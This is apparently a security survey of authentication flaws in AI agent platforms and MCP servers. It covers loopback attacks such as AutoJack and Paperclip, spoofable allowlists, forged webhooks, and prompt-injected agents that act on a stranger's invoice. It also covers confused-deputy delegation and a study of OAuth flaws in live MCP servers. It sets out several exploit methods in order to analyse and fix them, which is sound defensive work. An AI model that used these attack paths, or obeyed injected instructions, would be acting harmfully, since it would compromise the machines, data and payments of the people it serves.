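The second premise is false on a computer that several people share, because programs under other accounts can reach the same loopback address. The argument also fails on a computer with one user, because web browsers routinely run scripts written by strangers. When such a script contacts a local service, the connection comes from a local program, as the first premise requires. The user trusts that program, the browser, but the second premise doesn't extend that trust to the person who wrote the script.

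Browsers provide a partial defense. When a script opens certain kinds of connection, the browser adds an Origin header naming the site the script came from, so a local service can refuse connections from unfamiliar sites. This check matters most for WebSockets, which are two-way connections that stay open, because browsers let a page open a WebSocket to a different site and leave it to the receiving service to refuse.

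### AutoJack

Microsoft (2026) tested the loopback argument on AutoGen Studio, an interface for building prototypes with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for multi-agent systems. The researchers built a small agent that summarizes web pages and ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio. When they gave the agent the address of a hostile page, a script on that page contacted AutoGen Studio over loopback and started a program on the developer's machine. They named the attack AutoJack. The demonstration only required someone to ask for a summary of the page, but an attacker could also use prompt injection to send an agent there.

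AutoJack relied on three weaknesses in a WebSocket endpoint for MCP:

- The endpoint accepted connections only if their Origin header named the local machine. Microsoft argues that this works against a page in the user's own browser but not against one that a local agent opens.
- AutoGen Studio's central authentication code skipped all addresses for MCP, because the developers expected the endpoint to do its own check. The endpoint had none. This is the CWE-306 flaw.
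- The endpoint took the name of the program to start from the request itself, with no allowlist. Its purpose was to start MCP servers, but it would start anything.

The second weakness was that AutoGen Studio's MCP endpoint stayed open even when an operator turned on any of the three kinds of login, which protected the rest of the program. No available setting could fix this flaw, so it belongs in the network layer rather than the configuration layer.

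Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness is less convincing. Microsoft says a page inherits the local machine's identity because the agent's browser runs there. But a browser normally reports the site a page came from, wherever the browser is running, so the hostile page should have failed the check. Something else in the test set-up may have made the header acceptable. The broader objection to relying on origin checks still holds, because an agent that can run code can send requests without a browser and put any value in the header.

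Since the fix, the AutoGen Studio server stores the details of the program to start under a one-time identifier and refuses connections with an unknown identifier. Requests to MCP addresses now also go through the central authentication code. This helps only operators who have turned on a login, and the code still skips two other groups of addresses.

Few people were exposed. The Hacker News (2026) found that the stable release on PyPI, 0.4.2.2, lacks the vulnerable endpoint, but that two pre-release versions, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, contain it. This partly contradicts Microsoft's statement that the endpoint never appeared in a PyPI release and so affected only developers who built the program from the main branch on GitHub before the fix. A standard installation does not select pre-releases. Anyone who had installed one still had no fixed version on PyPI in June 2026 and had to take the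 repaired code from GitHub.

AutoJack is evidence that the loopback argument can fail in software that its makers describe as a research prototype. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its own tests, so we can't conclude from AutoJack that attackers commonly exploit this failure.

### Paperclip

An AutoGen Studio user could avoid AutoJack by keeping browsing agents off the machine, but Paperclip is an example of how the loopback argument can fail without one. Paperclip's developers describe it as a platform for running "zero-human companies" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*). Users can import a "company" from a bundle of files that define its agents and the commands they run, so importing a bundle amounts to installing a program. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) describes three flaws that researchers at Oasis Security found. The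 two that allowed code execution depended on how the owner had deployed Paperclip.

| Deployment mode | Who could attack | What Paperclip took for granted | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated, for a server with user accounts | Anyone who could reach the server | An account holder with an approved credential was someone the owner knew | 10.0 |
| Local, for a developer's own machine | The author of a web page the developer opened | A request over loopback came from the owner | 9.6 |

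Paperclip's authenticated mode required a login, but by default anyone could register without confirming an email address, so having an account did not show that someone was authorized to use the server. New users could then approve their own API credential. This gave them enough access to import a company, although creating one directly required an administrator. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) describes the attack as unauthenticated, which is fair in practice because the attacker needed only the server's address to begin.

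According to GitLab, Paperclip's local mode is the default for desktop installations and has no login. Paperclip treated every request over loopback as coming from an administrator. Oasis exploited this with DNS rebinding, which abuses the system that translates site names into network addresses. A developer opens a page on the attacker's site in an ordinary browser. The attacker then changes the address behind the site's name to the loopback address. The browser still treats it as the same site, so it lets the page's script send requests to Paperclip and read the replies.

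The third flaw, which scored 8.3, was that several endpoints did not check who was calling and gave out workflow data, agents' skill documentation and details of the installation. Layani explains that developers had to add an access check to each Paperclip endpoint separately, so forgetting one left that endpoint open. This flaw is less harmful than the other two, but Field Effect notes that the version numbers and settings it revealed could help an attacker plan the next step.

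Paperclip fixed all three flaws on April 16, 2026, in version 2026.416.0, before Oasis published its findings in August. Owners who had not updated by then were in more danger than before, because a module for the flaws was available for Metasploit, a common toolkit for testing and carrying out attacks.

### What a local service has to check

A local service needs a secret that is unique to each installation, because anyone could look up a password that came with every copy of the program. The program can generate a long random string when it first starts, save it in a file that only the owner's account can read, and require it on every connection, including WebSockets. Web pages and other users of the same computer cannot read the file.

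A service that requires the secret still needs to check where requests come from. If the owner uses the service through a browser, the browser may store the secret in a cookie and attach it automatically to requests triggered by another site's page. The service should therefore refuse a browser connection whose Origin header names an unfamiliar site. It should also check the Host header, which contains the hostname the browser used to reach the service. In DNS rebinding this is the attacker's hostname, so a service that accepts only its own names will refuse the request. A caller that is not a browser can put anything in either header, so the service needs the secret as well.

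In Langflow and Paperclip, authentication had to be added to each endpoint individually, and in AutoGen Studio the central code exempted a whole group of addresses on the assumption that they would be checked elsewhere. A safer design authenticates every request in one place, before it reaches any endpoint, except for requests to a short list of endpoints left open on purpose. Unauthenticated requests are then refused by default, even if an endpoint's developer forgot about authentication, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Developers need to review more closely what the open endpoints accept, as Langflow's public flows showed. Under Microsoft's guidance, which also applies the principle to start-up, a sensitive service should not listen on loopback at all unless it has authentication.

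These measures would stop the web pages in the AutoJack and Paperclip attacks, but not an agent that can read files under the owner's account, because it can read the secret too. Microsoft therefore recommends running a browsing agent under a different operating-system account, or in a container or virtual machine, and allowing the service to start only programs on an allowlist.

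## Checks that identify the wrong party or grant too much

People often use "weak authentication" for three different failures. A program may not check who is calling, as with Langflow's code checker. It may check but rely on an identity that an outsider can take over, such as a display name. Or it may identify the caller correctly but let them do more than they should.

Each failure needs a different fix. A program with no check needs a login. A program that identifies callers by display name already has a check but needs a better identifier, and one that gives every known caller an administrator's powers needs finer permissions.

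### Allowlists that accepted changeable names

Messaging platforms usually give a channel adapter both a permanent identifier, which the platform assigns, and a name, which the user chooses. The adapter could look up either in its allowlist. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories in their February set in which an adapter accepted the name, on platforms including Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and iMessage.

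On Nextcloud Talk, the chat service of the Nextcloud collaboration software, an owner could put "alice" on the allowlist to admit the account with that permanent identifier. The adapter also compared the entry with display names, so any other user could get in by changing theirs to "alice". OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) scores the flaw 9.3, although it affected only people who had installed the optional Nextcloud plugin. The fix removed the display name from the matching function and "name" from the function's possible results, so code that still expects a match by name now fails an automatic type check.

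Telegram gives every account a permanent number, but OpenClaw's allowlist accepted usernames, which users can register and later give up. Usernames are unique, so an attacker could not copy one that was in use, but if a trusted contact released a username, whoever claimed it next gained the contact's access. OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) rates this attack as difficult and gives it a CVSS 3.1 score of 5.9.

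OpenClaw's developers had written an automated test to check that the adapter accepted group messages from a sender listed by username, and it passed. When they fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.14, they renamed the test and reversed the required result, so it now passes only if the adapter blocks the message. The original test could not expose the flaw because it checked only that the adapter behaved as the developers intended, and the intended behavior was unsafe.

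Requiring numbers would have locked out contacts whom owners had listed by username, so OpenClaw added a repair command that tries to look up the number behind each username. The lookup finds the username's current holder. If a stranger has already taken over the username, the repair would make the stranger's access permanent, so owners should check the numbers it records.

Owners are tempted to list people by name because they know a friend's name but probably not their account number. OpenClaw's own sample configurations listed Discord users by name until February 2026, when the code change *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in* made permanent identifiers the default on six platforms, including Discord and Slack. ("allowFrom" is OpenClaw's allowlist setting.) Owners can still turn on matching by name through a setting that begins with "dangerously".

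The mistake nevertheless recurred on two of the six. OSV's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* (2026) describes a flaw that lasted until version 2026.5.7, and OSV's *OpenClaw: Slack allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (2026) describes one that lasted until 2026.5.3.

A permanent identifier also has to belong to the right party. OSV's *OpenClaw's commands.allowFrom sender authorization accepted conversation identifiers via ctx.From* (2026) reports that the command allowlist could treat a conversation's identifier as the sender's. If an owner had listed a group's identifier there, the people in that group could become authorized to give commands.

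### Forged platform messages

A permanent identifier is useful only if the message containing it came from the platform. Many platforms deliver messages by sending a request for each new event to a webhook, an address on the owner's side. Anyone who discovers the address can also send it a request that names any sender. To prevent forgery, the platform signs each request with a code calculated from the contents and a secret it shares with the owner. The adapter repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the codes differ.

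Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories on adapters that accepted requests without properly verifying them. The platforms include Slack, Matrix, Twilio, Telnyx and Discord. However, OpenClaw dismisses reports about Discord webhook signatures when they concern incoming paths that its code does not have.

Twilio, which connects programs to the telephone network, signs its webhook requests using the webhook's public address. Developers who test on their own computers often use ngrok, a service that gives a local program a public address and forwards requests to it. The forwarded requests show a local address, so the signature does not match. OpenClaw offered an option for ngrok's free tier that skipped the signature check on requests arriving over loopback. Because ngrok delivers outside requests over loopback, anyone who knew the public address could send forged call events.

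OpenClaw's documentation described this option as "less secure". With it on, the adapter skipped the signature check and would act on an identity that the sender made up. Both the option and the voice-call extension were off by default. OSV's *OpenClaw Twilio voice-call webhook auth bypass when ngrok loopback compatibility is enabled* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and classifies it as CWE-306, missing authentication. Since version 2026.2.14, the option lets OpenClaw reconstruct the public address and then verify the signature as usual, which shows that OpenClaw could have supported ngrok without skipping the check.

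A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. GitLab's *OpenClaw's voice-call Twilio replay dedupe now bound to authenticated webhook identity* (2026) describes a later flaw in which OpenClaw used a header that the signature didn't cover to detect repeated Twilio requests. Someone who had captured a signed request could change that header and resend it, and OpenClaw would treat the request as new.

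### Why separate adapters repeated one mistake

Suwansathit and colleagues blame the architecture more than any individual developer. Each adapter's developer followed one platform's conventions and had no shared code for identifying senders or verifying signatures. The platforms' documentation explained which identifiers were permanent, but each adapter was another chance for a developer to choose a convenient identifier instead. The researchers argue that one shared function, audited once, would have prevented all 13 allowlist flaws. This is probably too optimistic, because each adapter would still have to specify which fields are permanent, as with Nextcloud's.

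OpenClaw has since built a shared check, which it still calls experimental. According to OpenClaw's *Channel ingress API*, each adapter assigns each identifier one of four grades for how well the adapter's platform establishes it. Shared code then compares the grade with a required minimum.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A trusted connection ties this exact identifier to this sender | Discord user ID |
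| Asserted | A trusted party vouches for the sender, but not for the exact identifier | Slack user ID |
| Unverified | The identifier is exact and permanent, but nobody has proved who owns it | A field that an adapter omits when it grades a message's identifiers |
| Mutable | Someone can change the identifier, or several people can share it | Display name |

The default minimum is "asserted", so a match on a display name fails unless the owner lowers that minimum. Omitted fields have a fail-safe default, so an adapter that does not grade an identifier gets a refusal.

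With this design, each adapter declares which identifier it uses, so a reviewer doesn't have to search the matching code for it. But the declaration can be wrong, and OpenClaw acknowledges that only the adapter can observe how the platform delivered a message. A shared check also has to cover every route to a command. GitLab's *OpenClaw: Telegram interactive callbacks could skip commands.allowFrom* (2026) describes a flaw in which pressing a button in Telegram could mark a user as authorized before OpenClaw had checked the allowlist.

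### Known callers with too much authority

Several OpenClaw flaws gave correctly identified callers permissions meant for someone else. In one that OSV describes, a command reserved for the owner checked only whether the sender was allowed to give commands. OpenClaw had separately determined whether the sender was the owner, but the command didn't use that result. OSV's *OpenClaw: Gateway HTTP /sessions/:sessionKey/kill Reaches Admin Kill Path Without Caller Scope Binding* (2026) describes an endpoint for ending sessions that let any request with a valid token perform an administrator's action.

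Giving a client too much authority can also undermine the identity checks. OSV's *Privilege Escalation via chat.send to Allowlist Persistence* (2026) describes how a client with permission to write messages could edit the channel allowlists, a change only administrators should be able to make. A similar flaw let callers change command approvals through the gateway.

### Messages from another agent's session

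OpenClaw agents can send messages to each other's sessions. Model providers expect conversations to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored these messages under the role "user". Until version 2026.2.13, it did not label them with their origin, so the receiving agent, and any code that later read the conversation, could not distinguish them from messages the user had typed. An attacker who had manipulated one agent, for example through a malicious skill, could therefore instruct a second agent with the user's apparent authority.

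The fix added a provenance label that records whether a message came from an outside user, another session or an internal part of the system. The stored role is still "user", for compatibility with model providers, but OpenClaw now adds a visible note to the prompt when a message comes from another session. The code that builds long-term memory also skips these messages, so it no longer records another agent's instructions as the user's.

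The memory filter is a rule in code, whereas the note in the prompt works only if the model takes it into account. CIRCL's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026) therefore advises developers who cannot upgrade against basing authority on the role alone. Under later OpenClaw documentation, receiving agents should treat such messages as data from a tool. This case is close to mistaken identity. The sending agent was allowed to send a message, but the missing label gave that message the user's authority.

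### One edit permission on Google's platform

Dialogflow CX, Google Cloud's platform for building chatbots, has a feature called Code Blocks that lets developers add their own Python code to an agent. *Rogue Agent* (2026), from Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, explains how someone with permission to edit one agent that used Code Blocks could take over the others in the same project. An administrator could limit this permission to a single agent, but Code Blocks from every agent in the project ran in one shared environment, where code from one agent could replace the file that ran the code for all of them.

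The editor could then read customers' conversations with the other agents and make those agents send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password. The Hacker News (2026) points out that strangers could not do this. The realistic attacker was an insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first update in April 2026 and a complete fix in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google says that the flaw is fully mitigated, that it knows of no compromised customers, and that customers don't need to do anything. Varonis also knows of no attacks, but writes that it and Google recommend customers check their configurations for suspicious edits. Checking seems sensible, because Google's logs did not record the replaced file and an attacker could restore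 the original Code Block afterwards. Since victims would have had so little to notice, the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that there were none.

Google identified the editor correctly, and the permission applied to the right agent. But that limit stopped working once the agent's code ran, so a narrower permission would not have helped without better separation between the agents.

Other Dialogflow flaws let people with limited permissions gain broader access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes one that let people who could edit an agent's webhooks gain access across the project, until Google fixed it in February 2025. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026) covers a missing authorization check that could let certain users take over a project by importing a crafted playbook, a set of instructions for an agent. The security company Tenable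 found that some tools ran under Google's own service identity, which had broad permissions. Someone who could edit such a tool could use that identity to call cloud services they had no permission to call directly.

### The confused deputy

Tenable's finding is an example of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells Hardy's example. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory that also contained a billing file. A user gave the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file, although the user had no permission to write to it.

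*Proof-of-Continuity* defines the problem with four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. In Tenable's case, the user was the person editing the tool and the deputy was Google's service identity.

The definition is harder to apply when a request comes from a third party. Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one invoice contains an instruction to pay a stranger's account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a similar request through several agents. The first agent's task is only to read, but it passes the instruction to a finance agent without passing on that limit. The finance agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the request. The service authenticates its caller correctly but receives no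 information showing that the instruction came from a stranger.

The agents treat a stranger's words as the owner's, but their excess authority is a more basic problem, and stronger logins would not prevent it. Even if the software labeled the invoice correctly, it would still need a rule for what an agent may do after reading it.

### Whose authority applies

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) holds that an agent should act with the user's permissions, not its own. This stops an employee from using a privileged agent to look up colleagues' salaries, but it doesn't stop the invoice attack, because the owner is allowed to make payments. Using the stranger's permissions instead would block the payment, but it would also block legitimate bills that the owner had asked the agent to pay, because a supplier can't authorize payments from the owner's account either.

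It is best to check an agent's action against the authority that the owner granted for the task. A request to summarize an invoice grants permission to read it, and nothing in the invoice can add to that permission. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem similarly: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It requires software to be able to trace the authority at every step to a human's grant. The finance agent's credential might well trace back to the owner, so the trace also has to include what the grant was for.

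OpenClaw's configuration guard limits the model's authority by reserving some settings for the owner. Before version 2026.4.20, however, a manipulated model could change several of these settings, including the sandbox policy, according to OSV's *OpenClaw: Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings*.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a more general system that turns the user's request into a grant specifying the purpose and the permitted operations and destinations. An agent can pass on all or part of this grant but can never add to it, so a request to read could not give the finance agent the right to pay. The paper also proves that if an agent may send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent a leak there. For example, an agent with permission to answer a supplier's email could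 put the owner's private data in the reply.

If the owner does ask the agent to pay the invoices, the grant has to include payments, but someone still has to decide which accounts the agent may pay. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools or actions an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a call, such as the account or the amount, are authorized.

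In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a model's request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate, a control designed by Mellafe Zuvic, blocked the same request because the account was not on the operator's list of allowed accounts. ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to evade it and all 29 unauthorized calls from an AI attacker that learned why each call was blocked. Mellafe Zuvic also ran these tests, which covered a limited set of attacks. An early version of ScopeGate had let an invalid number past the spending limit.

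The list works only if the model cannot influence it. If the agent could add a payee after reading an invoice, the stranger who sent the invoice could use it both to request payment and to get onto the list. A person therefore has to approve each new supplier before the agent can pay them.

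## Delegated access through OAuth in remote MCP servers

An agent often needs notes, files, email or other data that its owner keeps on another company's server. If the owner gave the agent their password, it could do everything the owner can, and the owner could stop it only by changing the password. OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access that the owner can later withdraw. MCP uses OAuth for remote servers, which agents reach over a network. Local MCP servers get their credentials from the machine they run on.

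### Reading a user's notes

Suppose a user asks a desktop agent to find an old recipe in an online notes service that has a remote MCP server. In OAuth's terms, the agent's software is the client, and the MCP server, which holds the notes, is the resource server. An authorization server logs the user in and issues tokens. The notes company can run its own or rely on another company's. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the agent gets access in six steps:

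1. Discovery: The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply points to a document that names the authorization server it trusts.
2. Registration: The client obtains an identifier. The authorization server learns the client's name, which it will show to the user, and its redirect address, where it will send the result.
3. Consent: The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The user logs in there, so the client never sees the password, and decides whether this client may read the notes.
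4. Authorization code: If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived code. For a desktop program, this is usually a loopback address where the client is listening.
5. Token exchange: The client sends the code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token. This is a bearer token, so it works for anyone who presents it.
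6. Access: The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it before returning any notes.

The code passes through the browser, where another program may be able to intercept it. A website can prove its identity during the token exchange with a secret stored on its own server. A desktop program can't keep such a secret, because anyone with a copy of the program can extract it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) solves this by giving the client a new secret for each request. The client generates a long random string, called the verifier, and computes

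challenge = SHA-256(verifier),

where SHA-256 is a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The client sends the challenge in step 3 and the verifier in step 5. The authorization server issues a token only if the verifier produces the same challenge, so someone who has stolen only the code cannot use it.

PKCE ties the authorization code to whoever started the request, but an attacker who starts the request can choose their own verifier and will pass the check.

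The client also sends a random "state" value in step 3 and expects it back in step 4, so it can reject the result of a request it never made. It names the token's audience, which is the MCP server that the token is for. Without an audience check, a malicious MCP server could reuse a token it had received to access another server that trusts the same authorization server.

The token also has a scope, such as permission to read notes but not edit them. If the agent tries to edit one, the server rejects the request and names the missing scope, which the client must then request. The user normally consents only once for each scope, and Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, points out that an agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never imagined. If a prompt injection makes the agent read every note instead of one recipe, each request still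 carries a valid token.

### How MCP's rules changed

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024), released in November, did not include authentication or authorization and left clients and servers to agree on their own methods. The March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted OAuth 2.1 for servers reached over the web and required PKCE for all clients. Authorization itself remained optional, and still is in the July 2026 version, so an MCP server with no login complies with the specification.

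In June, a further revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added audience checks. Clients had to name the server each token was for, and servers had to reject tokens issued for other servers. The revision also separated the roles of MCP server and authorization server. Under the March text, one program could fill both.

Registration was harder to settle. In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an application through a web portal and receives an identifier and a secret (Parecki, 2025). That works well with one central service such as Google, but MCP users can enter the address of almost any server into almost any client, so the client's developer and the server's developer may never have heard of each other.

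MCP first relied on dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself by sending its name and redirect address to the authorization server. No person has to approve the registration. In an August 2025 post, MCP's maintainers wrote that each installation of the same program can create another record, that authorization servers have no safe way to tell a client that its identifier has expired, and that strangers can fill the database with registrations. A client can also register under any name.

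The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) changed dynamic registration from recommended to optional and preferred Client ID Metadata Documents. Under this method, the client's identifier is the web address of a file in which its developer lists the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. The authorization server downloads this file and refuses any redirect address that isn't listed. An attacker can give the address of a well-known client's file but cannot add their own website to the list.

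This protection is weaker for desktop programs, because their files list loopback addresses. A malicious program on the user's machine can claim a well-known client's identity and wait for the authorization code on one of those addresses, while the consent page shows the real client's name. MCP requires authorization servers to show the hostname of the redirect address and recommends an extra warning for loopback addresses. The maintainers also proposed letting a client's developer vouch for it with a signed statement, which would make impersonation harder.

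In July 2026, the next revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecated dynamic registration, but its removal is at least twelve months away. Clients must also store credentials separately for each authorization server. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires dynamically registered clients to register again instead of reusing their old credentials.

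The July revision also added a defense against mix-up attacks, based on a proposal by Lauber (2026). Suppose the agent uses the notes service and also a malicious service with its own authorization server. The malicious service may be able to trick the client into sending it a code that the notes service's authorization server issued. To prevent this, before opening the browser, the client now records which authorization server should respond. If the response names its issuer, the client must compare that name with its record and stop if they differ. The defense is incomplete because MCP only recommends that authorization servers include the issuer's name. If a server neither includes it nor has advertised that it will, the client proceeds without the check.

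*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) identifies six authorization changes in the July revision and notes that the ideas behind them were already familiar from OAuth. That familiarity is a reason to expect the changes to work, but the revision does not automatically update servers already in use.

### A count of live servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied deployed servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

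| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A static key is a string the client sends with every request, and it protects the server only while it stays secret. It can suit a single-user server, but unlike OAuth, it provides no standard way for many users to log in and give consent.

The servers without authentication let anyone call their tools, but many may have had little to protect. The researchers examined a random selection, whose size the paper does not give, and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one server meant for internal use let anyone who could connect to it search more than 5,000 records in a company's customer database. The records contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The missing login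 is recorded as CVE-2025-61510.

The 40.55% therefore measures the share of servers that have no check, not the share that leak private data. It also covers only servers that the two search engines could find. The researchers note that servers on private networks or behind firewalls may be missing.

### How 2,428 OAuth servers became 119

Zhou and colleagues next looked for flaws in the OAuth servers. Their method needed servers that support dynamic registration, because registering with each of the others by hand would have taken too long. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised it. The researchers then removed:

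- 387 duplicates, such as several addresses for one service
- 32 that turned out to require no authentication
- 316 that restricted access to a company's own users
- 207 that failed to connect or run properly
- 50 whose advertised registration did not exist
- 7 that returned a result without any action by the user

This left 119 servers. The researchers connected to them through the AI assistant in Visual Studio Code and recorded the traffic. Their software matched each authorization request with the resulting code and token exchange, since some flaws are visible only when these are viewed together. It checked for missing values and also sent altered requests, for example with a different redirect address. The researchers reviewed its 379 alerts by hand and confirmed 325. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

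All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in dynamic registration. The second figure can't be applied to OAuth servers in general, because the researchers selected servers that offer dynamic registration. Of the 2,428 servers, 1,118 (46%) advertised it. Zhou and colleagues overlook this selection when they cite the fact that all 1,118 servers offered dynamic registration as evidence that developers default to it.

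The 119 servers are also only 4.9% of the OAuth servers found. The researchers could not see whether the 316 servers with company-only access have the same flaws or are better protected against outsiders.

OAuth weaknesses are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen that tested 100 ordinary OAuth providers and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Exploiting many of the 325 MCP flaws would also require a user to follow an attacker's link and approve the request, so not all of them let an attacker take over an account at will.

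### Nine missing ties

Zhou and colleagues sort the flaws into nine types in four categories. In each type, the software fails to link two things that OAuth needs linked.

| Category | Flaw type | What the software fails to tie together | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration (115 servers) | Malicious registration | A client and a redirect address it can be trusted with | 114 |
| | Blind trust in the client | A client identifier and an actual registration | 12 |
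| Delegated authorization (18) | Inconsistent layers | The second service's code and the MCP server that requested it | 12 |
| | Nested context pollution | The result of the second login and the client that began the process | 7 |
| Open client environment (102) | PKCE downgrade | A code and the client that requested it | 81 |
| | Consent page bypass | The user's approval and the place where the code will go | 72 |
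| Common OAuth mistakes (34) | Open redirect | The redirect address in a request and the registered one | 28 |
| | Weak state | A response and the request that led to it | 3 |
| | Code replay | A code and a single use | 6 |

The last column adds up to 335, ten more than the paper's total, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Malicious registration is the most common type. An attacker registers a client whose redirect address is on the attacker's own site, then persuades a user to open a link to the real authorization server. The user logs in on a genuine page, but the authorization code goes to the attacker. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the request and knows the verifier. Seven of the nine CVEs from the study concern this type, including CVE-2026-26390 in a server that gives coding agents access to application error records.

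Accepting any redirect address may not always be a flaw, because dynamic registration exists to admit unknown clients, and a legitimate web-based client could be on any domain. MCP's maintainers point out that an attacker can also register a malicious redirect address when the server uses metadata documents. In both cases, they recommend restricting the trusted domains or warning the user about unfamiliar ones. Even if we exclude the whole registration category, at least 102 of the 119 servers had a flaw.

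A server that accepts any redirect address relies on the user to notice a suspicious one on the consent page. On 72 servers, that page did not show the redirect address, so users could not tell that the authorization code was going somewhere unexpected. The omission also makes it easier for a malicious program on the user's machine to impersonate a trusted client.

The 81 servers with PKCE flaws accepted requests that had no challenge or that used an older method in which the challenge is the verifier itself. A client that follows MCP's current rules always sends a challenge, and under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) it must stop if the authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE. The clients most at risk are therefore those that ignore these rules. Zhou and colleagues are right that the server should refuse both kinds of request, since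 it can't rely on every client to follow the rules.

The paper probably overstates the role of PKCE in the case of CVE-2025-69898, which affected a server for editing documents in an online workspace. The server accepted a redirect address on an attacker's site and also allowed requests without a PKCE challenge. According to the paper, the missing challenge let an attacker use the stolen authorization code. But the attacker wrote the request and could have included a challenge made from their own verifier. The more important fix is to accept only the exact redirect address that the client registered.

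Of the 28 servers with an open redirect, 15 accepted a completely different domain. The other 13 had milder faults, such as accepting a nonexistent page on the correct domain. The two remaining types of flaw, weak state values and code replay, were rare. A weak state value lets an attacker get a client to accept the result of a request it never made. Code replay means that a stolen authorization code keeps working after the real client has used it.

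Zhou and colleagues suggest that many developers implemented only what clients needed to connect, while the specification was changing quickly. The table is consistent with this explanation, because a server can omit most of these checks and still work normally for honest users.

### When the server is also a client

In the example so far, the notes company ran its own MCP server, but another company could instead build one to give agents access to the notes service. That server would be a resource server to the agent and an OAuth client to the notes service, so the user's approval would have to pass through two separate OAuth processes. Of the 119 servers, 81 (68.1%) worked this way.

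In the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the agent's client requests access from the MCP server, which sends the user's browser to the notes service. After the user approves, the notes service returns a code to the MCP server, which exchanges it for a notes token. The MCP server then issues its own token to the client and records which notes token it corresponds to.

Ordinary web login is simpler. When a website lets people sign in with Google, its developer registers the site once, keeps the secret on the site's server and specifies a redirect address in advance. An MCP server between agents and the notes service also has its own clients, which it may not have encountered before and which cannot store a secret securely. The only client visible to the notes service is the MCP server, which may use the same identifier for every user and every agent.

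Security guidance from the Model Context Protocol project describes how this can create a confused deputy. When the user first approves the MCP server, the notes service may store a cookie in the browser to avoid showing its consent page again. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server and gets the user to open a link. The notes service recognizes the MCP server and skips the consent page, and the MCP server sends its own authorization code to the attacker's client, which the user never approved.

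The notes service has made no obvious mistake, since the user did approve the MCP server. The MCP server must also ask whether the user approves this particular client. The guidance requires it to ask before it sends the user to the notes service, on a page that shows the client's name, the access requested and the redirect address, and to remember approvals separately for each client. Cloudflare, which provides software for building MCP servers, also tells its developers to ask first. Deprecating dynamic registration does not protect the servers that still offer it.

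The MCP server also has to keep track of where to send the user after the second login. Of the 81 servers, 40 put this information in the state value, which travels through the user's browser. Seven of them, including one that managed databases, accepted the value without checking whether someone had altered it, so an attacker could change the final destination and receive the code. The server should instead send a random value and keep the destination in its own records.

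Twelve servers required PKCE when the agent's client connected to them but did not use it for their own requests to the second service. Such inconsistencies are easy to miss in testing, because a developer who tests only the first connection will find that PKCE works.

Only 18 of the 81 servers (22%) had either of these delegation flaws, even though this design is supposed to be harder to secure. The 22% is not a full count of the design's problems, because the study has no separate type for servers that fail to ask for consent for each client. The consent page bypass type may cover some of those servers.

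MCP forbids a server from accepting a notes token from the agent's client and forwarding it, even though this would avoid the second OAuth process. The MCP server would be accepting a token issued for another service, and the notes service's logs could attribute the MCP server's requests to the wrong party. A thief who stole a token from one service could also use it at others that accept it. Separate tokens let each service check that a token was meant for it, but if the user withdraws the MCP server's access to the notes service, the MCP server must also stop accepting the token it gave to the agent.

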